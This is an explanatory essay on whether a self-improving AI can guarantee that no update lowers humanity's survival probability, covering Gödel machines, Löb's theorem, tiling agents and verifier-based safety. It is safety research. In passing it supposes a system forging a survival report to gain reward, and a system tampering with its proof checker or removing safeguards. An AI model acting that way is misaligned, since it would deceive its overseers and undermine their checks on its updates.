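# Can a self-improving AI guarantee that no update lowers the chance of human survival?

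## What the promise says and how to state it exactly

A self-improving AI system is one that changes itself or builds its successor, with or without human help. An update is any change that the system or its developers adopt, whether new weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), new code, tools or prompts, or a whole new model that replaces the old one. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed update. It can be a suite of automatic tests, a second AI model that reviews the first one's work, a committee of engineers, or a mixture of these.

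Under the no-decrease promise, a developer commits that no update it adopts will lower the survival probability. This is the probability, given stated evidence, that humanity does not go extinct by a stated date. An update lowers it if survival is less probable with the update than in the baseline, which is usually the situation in which the developer keeps the current version.

The idea of machines that design better machines goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and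 leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, sets this passage beside the claims AI companies make today. Good also called the machine the last invention people would need to make. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence there, but the longer version in a book excerpt on Bookmate adds the condition that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

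Good's opening claim is that people are more likely to survive with the machine than without it, whereas much of the later worry is that the opposite is true. The comparison could reverse if the machine failed to meet his condition of docility. Good made the comparison once, for the whole project, and the no-decrease promise applies it to every step.

AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI systems, though people still run it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), that means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, succeeded on their own at 46% of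 research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The newsletter thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally deployed model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk assessment.

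How far self-improvement goes is less clear than the percentages suggest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the research and finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further changes. It finds no demonstration yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Companies also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" covers. Some use it for any use of AI to help make better AI, while others reserve it for AI that does this fully autonomously, according to Fortune. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in the same article, points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which fits the broad definition. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) treats control as the important distinction. It considers AI normal as an input to AI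 research, but considers it a bad idea for AI to direct the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. This distinction matters less for the no-decrease promise than for policy. The promise covers updates written by people and by programs, because either kind can make extinction more likely.

### The formula

Let S stand for the event that humanity does not go extinct before the chosen date, and E for the evidence in hand when the decision comes up. An update meets the promise when

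P(S | adopt the update, E) ≥ P(S | keep the current version, E)

where the vertical bar reads "given". A gate that enforces the promise accepts an update only if the left side is at least as large as the right.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the same set-up. In it, p is the current system, q is the proposed one, and J is the true score, which measures whatever the developers ultimately care about. An update is a strict improvement if J(q) > J(p), and the gate is a program that always halts and answers yes or no. The no-decrease promise takes J to be the probability of survival and requires only that J(q) ≥ J(p), so that a change that doesn't affect survival, such as a better spell-checker, may pass. The set-up also separates the true score from the gate's verdict and allows for a true score that no program can compute. This fits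 survival well, since nobody can measure its probability directly.

The formula concerns an update's net effect on the chance of human survival. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists changes to hardware, learning, code and goals, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's view that no change is strictly an improvement, because each one brings gains in some areas and losses in others. Suppose an update makes a system better at spotting dangerous pathogens but also easier to hijack. The left side of the formula combines both effects.

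A more capable system also doesn't automatically raise the survival probability. Turchin compares two AI systems with about the same average performance. One completes ten tasks out of ten, while the other takes on harder tasks, completes nine and fails badly at the tenth. A research laboratory might reasonably prefer the second system, but anyone worried about a single catastrophic failure would prefer the first.

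The word "given" can also be misread. The promise concerns what the update causes, but the fact that a developer adopted an update can itself be evidence about survival. Suppose a developer tends to adopt updates in a hurry when the world is becoming more dangerous. Learning that it adopted one then lowers the estimated chance of survival, even if the update itself does no harm. With careful testing, learning of an adoption raises the estimate, because it suggests that the tests went well. To exclude both effects, "adopt" and "keep" must refer to two actions the developer could take in the same situation, with the same evidence in E on both sides. Statisticians mark this reading by writing do(adopt) instead of "adopt".

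### What has to be fixed first

The formula still leaves some details unspecified. Two people who agree on every symbol can fill in those details differently and so disagree about whether an update breaks the promise.

The promise has to specify whose probability it refers to. Humanity's survival to 2100 is a one-time event, so its probability can't be measured as a frequency and has to be somebody's estimate. Good was comfortable with such estimates as a Bayesian statistician. In Gizmodo's account, a Bayesian starts from a personal belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the developer estimates the probability at 0.80 without the update and 0.81 with it, while an outside reviewer estimates 0.80 and 0.79. The update then keeps the promise by the developer's estimate but breaks it by the reviewer's. Insiders and outsiders may also have different evidence. For example, Anthropic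 redacted most of what the independent evaluator had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Another problem with letting the system supply the estimate is that the update may change the estimator. Suppose the old version estimates the chance of survival at 0.80 if the developer keeps the old version and 0.77 if the developer installs the new one. Once installed, the new version estimates the chance at 0.85. Comparing 0.85 with 0.80 would suggest an improvement, but the new version may only be more optimistic. Both sides of the formula must therefore use the same estimator, chosen before the update.

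The promise has to name a date, because an update can lower the chance of survival to one date and raise it to a later one. For example, an update that speeds up technical progress can bring forward both dangers and the means of dealing with them. Suppose it lowers the probability of survival to 2035 from 0.98 to 0.97 and raises the probability of survival to 2100 from 0.80 to 0.85. It then breaks the promise for 2035 and keeps it for 2100. A promise about surviving "for ever" rules nothing out if the yearly chance of extinction is constant. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of surviving n years is 0.999 to the power n, which is about 0.37 after a thousand years and about 0.00005 after ten thousand. In the limit both sides of the formula are zero, so every update passes.

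**Against which baseline.** The baseline, "keep the current version", changes with every update. After ten updates, the promise compares the eleventh successor with the tenth. Using this baseline also means assuming that the current version should be running at all. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.70 with the current version, 0.72 with the update, and 0.78 if the developer switches the system off. The update raises the chance relative to the current version but lowers it relative to switching the system off. The chance of survival if the current version is kept also depends on what rival developers do in the meantime.

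**Which later decisions.** Imagine an update that takes the survival probability from 0.80 to 0.78 but makes possible a further update that would take it to 0.90. If the calculation stops at the first step, the step breaks the promise. If it assumes that the further update will follow, the left side of the formula is 0.90 and the step passes easily. Most real cases lie in between. Let r be the probability that the further update really does follow. The left side is then

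0.78 × (1 − r) + 0.90 × r = 0.78 + 0.12 × r

and it reaches 0.80 when r is one sixth. So a developer who believes there is better than a one-in-six chance of completing the plan can take the losing step and still claim to keep the promise.

That allowance is open to abuse, because a developer can excuse almost any present loss by pointing to a large enough future gain. But refusing to count later steps rules out every route that lowers the chance of survival before raising it, including a period of risky testing that would make all later versions safer. The baseline should also count later decisions. Keeping the current version today leaves the developer free to adopt something better next month, and if that option brings the right side up to 0.88, then r has to be at least five sixths. An irreversible change would remove some of those options, and the calculation should include that loss.

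The full promise is that, by a named assessor's estimate, humans are at least as likely to survive to a named date if the developer adopts the update as if it takes the baseline course. The estimate is fixed before the update and based on listed evidence, and it assumes that the developer follows a stated plan after either choice.

### The estimate can fall while the promise holds

A rational assessor can guarantee that the estimated chance of survival will never go down only if the estimate never changes at all, so the promise is not that guarantee.

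The proof is short. Call today's estimate M₀, and suppose a test tomorrow will come out either good or bad. By the ordinary rules of probability,

M₀ = P(good) × P(S | good) + P(bad) × P(S | bad).

Today's estimate is thus a weighted average of the two estimates it may turn into. If one of them is higher than M₀, the other must be lower. So if neither is lower, neither can be higher, and the test can't change the estimate. The same holds for any number of outcomes. If M₁ is tomorrow's estimate, the expected value of M₁ − M₀ is zero, and a quantity that is never negative and averages zero must be zero, except in outcomes with probability zero.

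LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the result its popular name and notes that it is also called "the law of total expectation" and "the law of iterated expectations". Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. A small chance of a large fall in the estimate can therefore balance a large chance of a small rise. An assessor may reasonably expect good news from a safety test, as long as bad news would lower the estimate by correspondingly more than good news would raise it.

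The argument gives a stronger result when carried through to the end date. By then it is settled whether humans have survived, and an imagined onlooker would put the probability at 1 or at 0. An estimate of 0.80 today therefore amounts to an 80% chance of ending at 1 and a 20% chance of ending at 0. An estimate that starts above zero and never falls can't end at 0 in any possible future, so it ends at 1 in all of them, which means the assessor was certain of survival from the start. Good avoided this kind of certainty about God. According to Gizmodo, he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no data could have changed his mind if he had disbelieved totally.

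A worked example shows how this sits with the promise. A developer puts the survival probability at 0.80 on the assumption that the current version stays in use. A test is due. There is a 25% chance of a bad result, after which the estimate would be 0.60, and a 75% chance of a good one, after which it would be about 0.867. The average checks out:

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.867 ≈ 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.80.

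The test reveals a fault that was already there, and the estimated probability of survival falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The developer then finds and adopts an update that repairs part of the fault and raises the estimate to 0.65. The estimate is still lower than it was before the test, but the update met the promise because the developer was choosing between 0.65 with the update and 0.60 without it.

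An update can also break the promise even when the survival estimate rises overall. Suppose the result is good and the estimate rises from 0.80 to 0.867, but the developer then adopts an update that lowers it to 0.84. The estimate is still higher than it was at the start, but the update broke the promise. A chart of survival estimates over time is therefore a poor way to check whether a developer has kept the promise. Checking this requires two estimates for each decision, one for adopting the update and one for keeping the current system, both based on the evidence available when the decision was made.

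A careful reader may object that a rational developer would have foreseen the repair. That is right, and it changes the starting figure. If the developer already knows that the update will be available after a bad result, the estimate before the test should be

0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.867 ≈ 0.8125.

From there it goes to 0.65 or 0.867, and the average is again exact. Foresight raises the initial estimate but doesn't prevent the fall.

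The promise's benefit is the difference between 0.8125 and 0.80. We can track the probability of survival, assuming no further updates, through a series of tests and updates. A test can raise or lower this probability but leaves it unchanged on average, and an update that meets the promise never lowers it. So if every update meets the promise, the final probability expected on the first day, averaged over everything the tests might reveal, is at least as high as the starting probability (mathematicians call this kind of sequence a submartingale).

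How reassuring that is depends on how accurate the estimates are. The argument assumes a single coherent assessor who revises by the rules of probability, and its guarantees apply only to that assessor's estimates. If those estimates are badly wrong, a developer can meet the promise on paper at every step while the real danger grows. The martingale property offers a rough check. If each of ten tests had a three-in-four chance of raising the estimate, independently of the others, the chance that all ten did so would be about 6%. If a company's published estimate of safety only ever goes up, the company may have been lucky, or it may be basing its revisions on something other than the evidence.

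### Three promises that sound alike

The no-decrease promise is easy to confuse with two other commitments, because "our updates won't make things more dangerous" could mean any of the three.

A cap on total risk limits the probability of catastrophe across a whole series of updates. The developer sets a risk budget, say 1%, and promises that the probability of ever adopting an update that causes a catastrophe will stay below it. An absolute level is a fixed minimum for the survival probability, such as 0.95, regardless of what that probability was before.

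Updates can stay within a risk budget and still break the no-decrease promise, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the budget allows a 1% total chance that updates cause extinction. A hundred updates that each carry a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, with no benefit to survival, add up to at most 1%. They stay within the budget, but each one breaks the no-decrease promise. Now suppose a single update has a 2% chance of causing extinction but, if it doesn't, reduces other dangers enough to raise the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.85. Adopting it gives a survival chance of 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.833. That is higher than 0.80, so the update keeps the no-decrease promise, even though its 2% risk is twice the budget.

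Keeping the chance of survival above a fixed floor and never lowering it are separate requirements, and neither implies the other. A fall from 0.99 to 0.96 stays above a floor of 0.95 but breaks the no-decrease promise. A developer who starts at 0.50 and never does anything to lower it keeps the no-decrease promise, though most people would find those odds intolerable.

Judgements about real systems often take the absolute form. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. That judgement describes a level of risk, so it would be just as true if the previous models had been safer. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards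 before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. This requirement is also absolute, so a developer could meet it with a model somewhat more dangerous than the last.

The right choice among these depends on how high one thinks the present risk is. If it is low, a floor or a budget is the more natural demand, since it allows tiny losses in exchange for large benefits. If the risk is already high, a floor may be out of reach, and a promise not to make things worse becomes more attractive, though also less reassuring.

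### Never updating, and what survival leaves out

The one sure way for a developer to keep the no-decrease promise is to reject every update, because then no adopted update can lower the survival probability.

Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if every update it accepts is an improvement, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Applied to the promise, a sound gate never accepts an update that lowers the survival probability, and a complete gate never rejects one that leaves it the same or higher. A gate that rejects every update is sound, because soundness only concerns what a gate accepts, but it will usually be very far from complete. The promise as stated requires only soundness, so a useful version must also include a requirement on how many good updates the gate accepts.

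Refusing all updates doesn't keep the survival probability constant either. The world keeps changing around a frozen system, so the estimate may fall from 0.80 to 0.60 for reasons unrelated to the system, without breaking the promise. If Good was right that survival depends on building the machine early, refusing updates is the dangerous choice. He may well have been wrong, but the formula can't settle the question because it never penalises the developer for rejecting an update.

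Refusing an update can also forfeit benefits other than survival. Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* gives the potential benefits as a first reason, and points to the diseases that cause so much of the world's daily suffering. The formula captures very little of this benefit. A cure for a disease that kills a million people a year would hardly change the probability of human extinction. If the update that delivered the cure also lowered the survival probability from 0.8000 to 0.7999, the promise would forbid the update, however many lives the cure saved.

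The formula also leaves out how many people survive and how they live. S is true whether humanity is flourishing at the chosen date or reduced to a few thousand people in captivity. An update that raised the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.81 by taking every important decision out of human hands would pass. OpenAI's stated aim, in the proposal People Matters describes, is for people to remain in control of the future, which is a different and much more demanding condition than some people still being alive.

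## Proving each change beneficial before making it

A developer who wants to accept some updates without ever lowering the chance of human survival needs a test that no harmful update can pass. Under the strictest candidate, the developer makes an update only after a person or program has proved mathematically that it does no harm.

Proof suits this problem because it can establish how a program will behave without anyone running it, and nobody can test for extinction by running an update many times and counting how often humans survive. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) deals with a milder form of this difficulty, in which a machine that lives only once can't test a lifelong plan before committing to it.

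Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Each line is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the whole proof. The proof is no less valid if the system that found it is far cleverer than its overseers, or even hostile to them. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. She proposes requiring self-modifying programs to supply a proof with each modification.

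### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Nobody has built a full version.

The machine starts with two pieces of software that share its computing time. The initial solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself. The machine's utility, the quantity it tries to increase, is usually its expected total reward from now until the end of its life.

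The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into the first version:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- Initial-state axioms list what that memory contains at the start, including the program's own code.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each action and the value of each rewarding input.
- Environment axioms limit how the outside world may respond. They can name a set of possible worlds and assume only that the real one is among them.
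- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and the rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Utility axioms state the overall goal.

The machine can also turn an observation into a theorem, so that fresh evidence can serve as a line in a proof.

Checking all possible proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The searcher instead runs short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If one of these programs would find a proof in n steps, the whole search takes at most n steps multiplied by a constant that grows with the program's length. In a language with only two instructions, the constant is about a million for a program twenty instructions long and about a trillion for one of forty. The machine may later prove that a faster search is worth adopting, and switch to it.

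The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program at time t₁ > utility of continuing with the old program at time t₁

Here t₁ is slightly in the future, which leaves time to check the proof and make the switch. Once the machine has the proof, it hands control to the new program, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

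The right side of this inequality includes the value of every better rewrite the old program might find later, since that program would go on searching. Schmidhuber derives the global optimality theorem from this. If the utility function can be written down formally and the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction), then any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

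That last step needs axioms that are true as well as consistent. Consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly, and the machine can then prove false things about what will happen, so the theorem would not guarantee a real gain. "Global" is also relative, because the comparison is with what this particular searcher would have found.

Schmidhuber gives a second version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change won't lower utility. This is the no-decrease promise, with utility in place of survival. It also settles which later decisions to count, because each side of the inequality includes everything the machine would do afterward.

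Readers asked Schmidhuber what would stop later self-changes from being destructive. He answered that the first proof already covers them. The machine calculates utility through the end of its life, so it makes a change only if it can prove the change is useful given all the later changes it leads to. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

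### Putting survival in place of reward

This machine can screen updates for the promise if its utility is 1 when humanity survives to the chosen date and 0 when it doesn't. Expected utility is then the probability of survival, and the version of the target theorem with ≥ becomes the inequality that defines the promise.

Most of the axioms look obtainable, at least in principle, but the environment axioms do not.

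| Axioms | What they would have to cover | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How every chip changes state, with the probability of faults | Chip designers and data-centre engineers |
| Initial state | The exact code and weights at the start | The developer, by copying them |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of symbols | Mathematicians, from textbooks |
| Reward and utility | What counts as human survival, and by what date | People, by decision |
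| Environment | How people, governments, rival developers and other AI systems would respond to anything the system does | Nobody at present |

The definition of survival must refer to the state of the world, not to the machine's inputs. In Schmidhuber's examples, reward arrives as an input, such as a particular pair of bits. If the axioms assigned value to a message reporting that people were alive, the machine might prove that forging it was an improvement.

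Broad environment axioms are more likely to be true but make less provable. Take axioms that allow two possible worlds. In one of them an update raises the survival probability from 0.80 to 0.81, and in the other it lowers it to 0.79. If the axioms don't specify how likely each world is, no proof exists in either direction and the gate rejects the update. If they give the favourable world a weight of w, the survival probability with the update is

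0.81 × w + 0.79 × (1 − w) = 0.79 + 0.02 × w

which reaches 0.80 when w is one half. With w at 0.6 the machine can prove that the update keeps the promise, and with w at 0.4 it can prove the opposite. The weight is somebody's judgement about the world, and the proof adds nothing to the evidence for it. Whether anyone could write an adequate description of the world is a research problem of its own.

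For some updates, the proof hardly depends on that description. Schmidhuber points out that the machine needs to prove only which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. A developer might prove that a new version gives exactly the same outputs as the old one, at exactly the same times, while using less memory. As long as nobody uses the freed memory for something else, the new version affects the world just as the old one did, so the probability of human survival is the same with either version, whatever that probability is.

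The argument no longer works if the timing changes. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine can easily prove that this is worthwhile when its goal is reward, but if the goal is human survival, a system that improves itself twice as fast may be exactly what people are worried about.

### Löb's theorem

Even with perfect axioms, a self-improving system faces a difficulty when its successor will also act on proofs, because the system must reason about proofs it hasn't seen.

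Let T be the axioms and rules that the system reasons with, and let φ be any statement. Write □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which can be expressed in T because a proof is a string of symbols and T includes enough arithmetic to describe strings. The formula □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, although one would expect T to prove it for every φ.

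The derivation relies on three facts about T. First, whenever T proves a statement, it also proves that it does so. Second, T can prove this first fact about itself. Third, if T proves both "A implies B" and A, then it proves B, and T can prove this fact too. The derivation also needs a self-referential sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Gödel's methods provide such a sentence for any φ.

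1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L. It therefore also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. T proves □L → □□L. Combined with step 1, this gives □L → □φ.
3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. With step 2, this gives □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With step 3, it proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then a consistent T can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

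### Why trust weakens with each generation

Consider a successor that takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The predecessor reads the successor's code and confirms that it works this way. So for any action b that the successor takes, the predecessor knows that T proves "b is safe". It now wants to conclude that b really is safe, and for that it needs

□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

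for every possible action b. If the predecessor also reasons in T, Löb's theorem applies. A system that could prove all these statements would prove every action safe, including the release of a lethal virus. A consistent T can prove them only for actions that it can already prove safe without the successor's help.

The predecessor can draw the conclusion if it reasons in a stronger system, T+1, which is T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But the predecessor's own predecessor then needs T+2, and so on. An AI that starts at T+5 can approve a successor at T+4, and after five approvals the chain reaches T and stops. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps.

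Each step down also makes the successor mathematically weaker, whereas the point of self-improvement was to make it stronger. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic proves, for each starting height separately, that the player always wins, but only the next system up proves it for all heights at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that share its important properties, so that those properties repeat from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

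The obstacle would disappear if the predecessor could foresee everything its successor would do. It could then check the proof behind each action, which it can do within T. But a successor that predictable isn't much of an improvement. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The problem is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. In formal work, the predecessor may likewise prove statements that begin "for every action the successor takes", but may not rely on knowing which actions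 those will be.

The obstacle doesn't refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only the switches the machine actually makes. But it suggests that the machine may rarely find the proofs it needs when the new program would also act on its own proofs. Moser and colleagues describe research on the problem as a search for agents that can reason about successors without falling into inconsistency or conservatism.

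### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest workaround is to forbid successors from replacing the checker. People accept T on other grounds, such as its long record in mathematics, and build a checker that no update can change. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to join the research on tiling, asked whether a system with a "fixed meta level" like this could still be very powerful. It might be, but it could never adopt better standards of proof, and the people in charge would have to prevent it from tampering with the checker.

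Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions in which a system approves successors as strong as itself. One uses an infinite series of theories, in which theory n accepts the proofs of the next theory provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. This condition avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but the theories also prove that such a contradiction exists, and few people would want to hand important decisions to a system that concludes standard set theory is inconsistent.

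The other construction, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, adds an unknown whole number κ to the axioms. If κ is greater than zero and the system proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. So if the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the predecessor can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Trust still drops by one at each generation, but both generations use the same axioms, and κ has no stated value that could run out. Anyone outside the system can see that the axioms are consistent for every value of κ, and so conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum discussion, stresses that such an agent never "discovers" anything about κ and can always approve its successor. It remains unclear what κ stands for, and therefore what a system with these axioms would believe about the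 world.

The same discussion distinguishes a maximizer, which looks for the best possible plan, from a "meliorizer", which looks only for a plan better than some fallback. An AI that kept the no-decrease promise would be close to a meliorizer, with the baseline as its fallback. Meliorizers are among the few kinds of agent that provably tile, although according to the discussion they have other problems.

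**Comparing the successor with its predecessor.** *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* borrows from game theory the idea that programs able to read each other's code can prove that they will cooperate. In its toy model, a program X is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it and every successor down the line say yes to chocolate. To set aside the difficulty of finding proofs, the model lets X consult an oracle that reveals at once whether Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) proves a given statement.

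X could accept Y only if arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, but then it would have to reject an exact copy of itself. A looser rule is to accept Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", but under this rule X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate. To see why, call the quoted statement p. If arithmetic proves p, then X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, which means p is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □p → p, where □p means "arithmetic proves p". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves p, so X accepts Y, whatever program Y is.

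The repaired rule counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses, and so on. X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X always accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If the theorems of arithmetic are true, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. X accepts copies of itself under this rule. Löb's theorem no longer makes X accept everything, because X's safety over n + 1 steps guarantees Y's safety over only n steps, and the argument needs n + 1.

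This result favours the no-decrease promise over more absolute ones. A program that requires proof that its successor is safe outright rejects even a copy of itself, while one that requires only that its successor be at least as safe as itself can accept the copy. But the result relies on an oracle that no computer can provide. It also assumes that the truth of arithmetic is known from outside and that a single step is easy to judge. It is easy to check whether a program said yes to chocolate, but hard to check how a single action affects human survival.

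**Using probabilities.** *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues had proposed a form of probabilistic reflection, in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system avoids the contradictions by knowing those probabilities to any desired accuracy short of exactness, but no real computer could run it.

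Logical induction, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as betting odds and requires them to be hard to exploit. A system using it develops reasonable beliefs about its own reasoning only as it continues to think. According to Demski and colleagues, its early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious weakness if the method is used to approve updates that could affect human survival, because an early mistake may cause extinction.

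Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, instead of requiring proof before each action. One version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that other version. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose what they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face.

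The main theorem is that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. Another is that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. The agent must also know which decision rule it follows, and its separate choices must be coordinated. Without coordination, it can get a worse result than it could have had. For example, an agent might choose between a green and a red button twice, with its memory wiped in between, and earn $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red and earns $5 instead of $10.

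The fifth assumption is the hardest to accept. The agent must estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it already knew what they were. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results mathematical sketches and say tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

The theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no motive to remove a safeguard. It doesn't cover updates that the developers make. It also doesn't ensure that the agent's values are good, since an agent that cared nothing for human survival could meet all five assumptions and still tile.

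A 2026 follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the fifth assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its future choice by at most ε, modifying itself can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The paper also argues that these errors tend to zero on average for an agent that learns over many rounds.

A system whose average error falls towards zero may still threaten human survival. If it makes a serious mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, it will have made 11 by round 1,024, an average of about 1%. The average keeps falling, but the mistakes never stop, and one of them may be fatal. One version of the argument also requires the agent to explore its environment, which is a dangerous way to learn about irreversible changes. Demski and colleagues also mention that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it can't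 see all the consequences in finite time.

In *Coherent Care*, an essay written while preparing the next tiling theorem, Demski describes another problem. Updateless decision theory needs a prior, a set of starting beliefs that the decision problem doesn't supply. He considers this especially serious where humans and AI systems must trust each other while describing the world in different terms. A proof about human survival would need to connect those descriptions.

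All these results concern idealized agents with rules short enough to write on a page, whereas current systems consist largely of learned weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that developers must recheck any guarantee once the improver has been revised. It treats as an open question how such guarantees can last when language models repeatedly revise the improvement process.

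### How much of the promise a proof could secure

Even if a system could prove that each update meets the inequality and could trust its successors to do the same, the guarantee would still depend on the axioms. Let q be the assessor's probability that the axioms are wrong in some way that matters, and assume that q doesn't depend on whether the developer adopts the update. The update doesn't lower the chance of survival if the axioms are right, and at worst it turns certain survival into certain extinction if they are wrong. It therefore lowers the survival probability by at most q.

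With q at 5%, a valid proof limits the loss to five percentage points, but the promise allows no loss. To keep the promise in the worst case, the system would have to prove a gain g such that (1 − q) × g is at least q. For q = 5%, g must be at least about 5.3 percentage points, and few single updates could raise humanity's chances by that much.

Proof does much better than testing over a long series of updates. If a hundred proofs rest on the same axioms, either the axioms are right and none of the updates does harm, or they are wrong and the total loss can't exceed the whole survival probability. The bound on the total loss is therefore still q, as it is for one update. A gate that relies on tests and wrongly accepts 5% of harmful updates would let through at least one of a hundred harmful updates more than 99% of the time, if its errors were independent.

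However, a single false axiom can undermine all hundred proofs at once, and further proofs from the same axioms won't necessarily reveal it. Requiring a proof will also block good updates when no proof exists or the searcher can't find one in time. The method could reliably show, through many generations, that an update does no harm if an agreed description of the world is correct. People would still have to supply that description and decide how much to trust it.

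## Proving safety against a model of the world

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine both searches for proofs about itself and checks them. Other researchers would give the checking to a separate verifier that the system can't alter. The system could still propose updates, but the verifier would accept or reject them using a mathematical description of the world that people have written or inspected.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls designs of this kind "guaranteed safe" AI. The world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. The specification defines precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a guarantee that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. This guarantee can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

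One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, and its specification caps the risk that someone could use a sequence to make a pathogen or a poison. An AI system may propose any sequence, but the machine makes only those for which the verifier can show that the risk stays under the cap.

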